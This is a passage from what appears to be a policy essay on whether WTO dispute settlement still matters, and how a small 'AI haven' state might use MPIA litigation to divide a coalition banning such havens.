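There is a good case that winning at the WTO does not matter. The United States has kept its steel tariffs despite losing there, and Antigua has waited almost two decades for a result. Howse describes how the second Trump administration's tariffs ignore agreed ceilings and treat countries differently, and notes that some governments have retaliated without waiting for a ruling. *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (Spisak, 2026) reports that after the Yaoundé conference, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the WTO would play only a "limited role" in future. On this view, the market state should design its ban for safety and diplomacy and disregard trade law.

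Howse takes a less extreme view. He says that law can change how governments argue and what they ask for, even when compliance is poor, and that the trading system has always accommodated power. It survived an American threat to leave in the 1950s and Richard Nixon's 10% import surcharge in 1971. Robert Wolfe warned a Canadian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that uncertainty and costs will rise for everyone if the WTO fades and trade splits into many small agreements (Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026)).

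Governments' behaviour is better evidence than either argument. In November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5%, although the United States can appeal any report into the void. Brazil must expect some benefit from a favourable ruling, perhaps in negotiations or at home. The MPIA is stronger evidence, because its participants have given up the option of appealing into the void in disputes with one another. They include most of the large markets that a coalition against AI havens would need.

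A well-advised host state would therefore join the MPIA and sue the EU, Japan or Canada first, rather than the United States, because a win against any of them would be binding. Under the stronger certification plan, the losing government could lose its certificate if it lifted the ban. If it kept the ban, it would be openly defying a system it had promised to uphold. Other members of the coalition would have to decide whether to punish it for obeying the ruling. A small haven could do considerable harm by dividing the coalition in this way, even though it cannot do much by retaliating.
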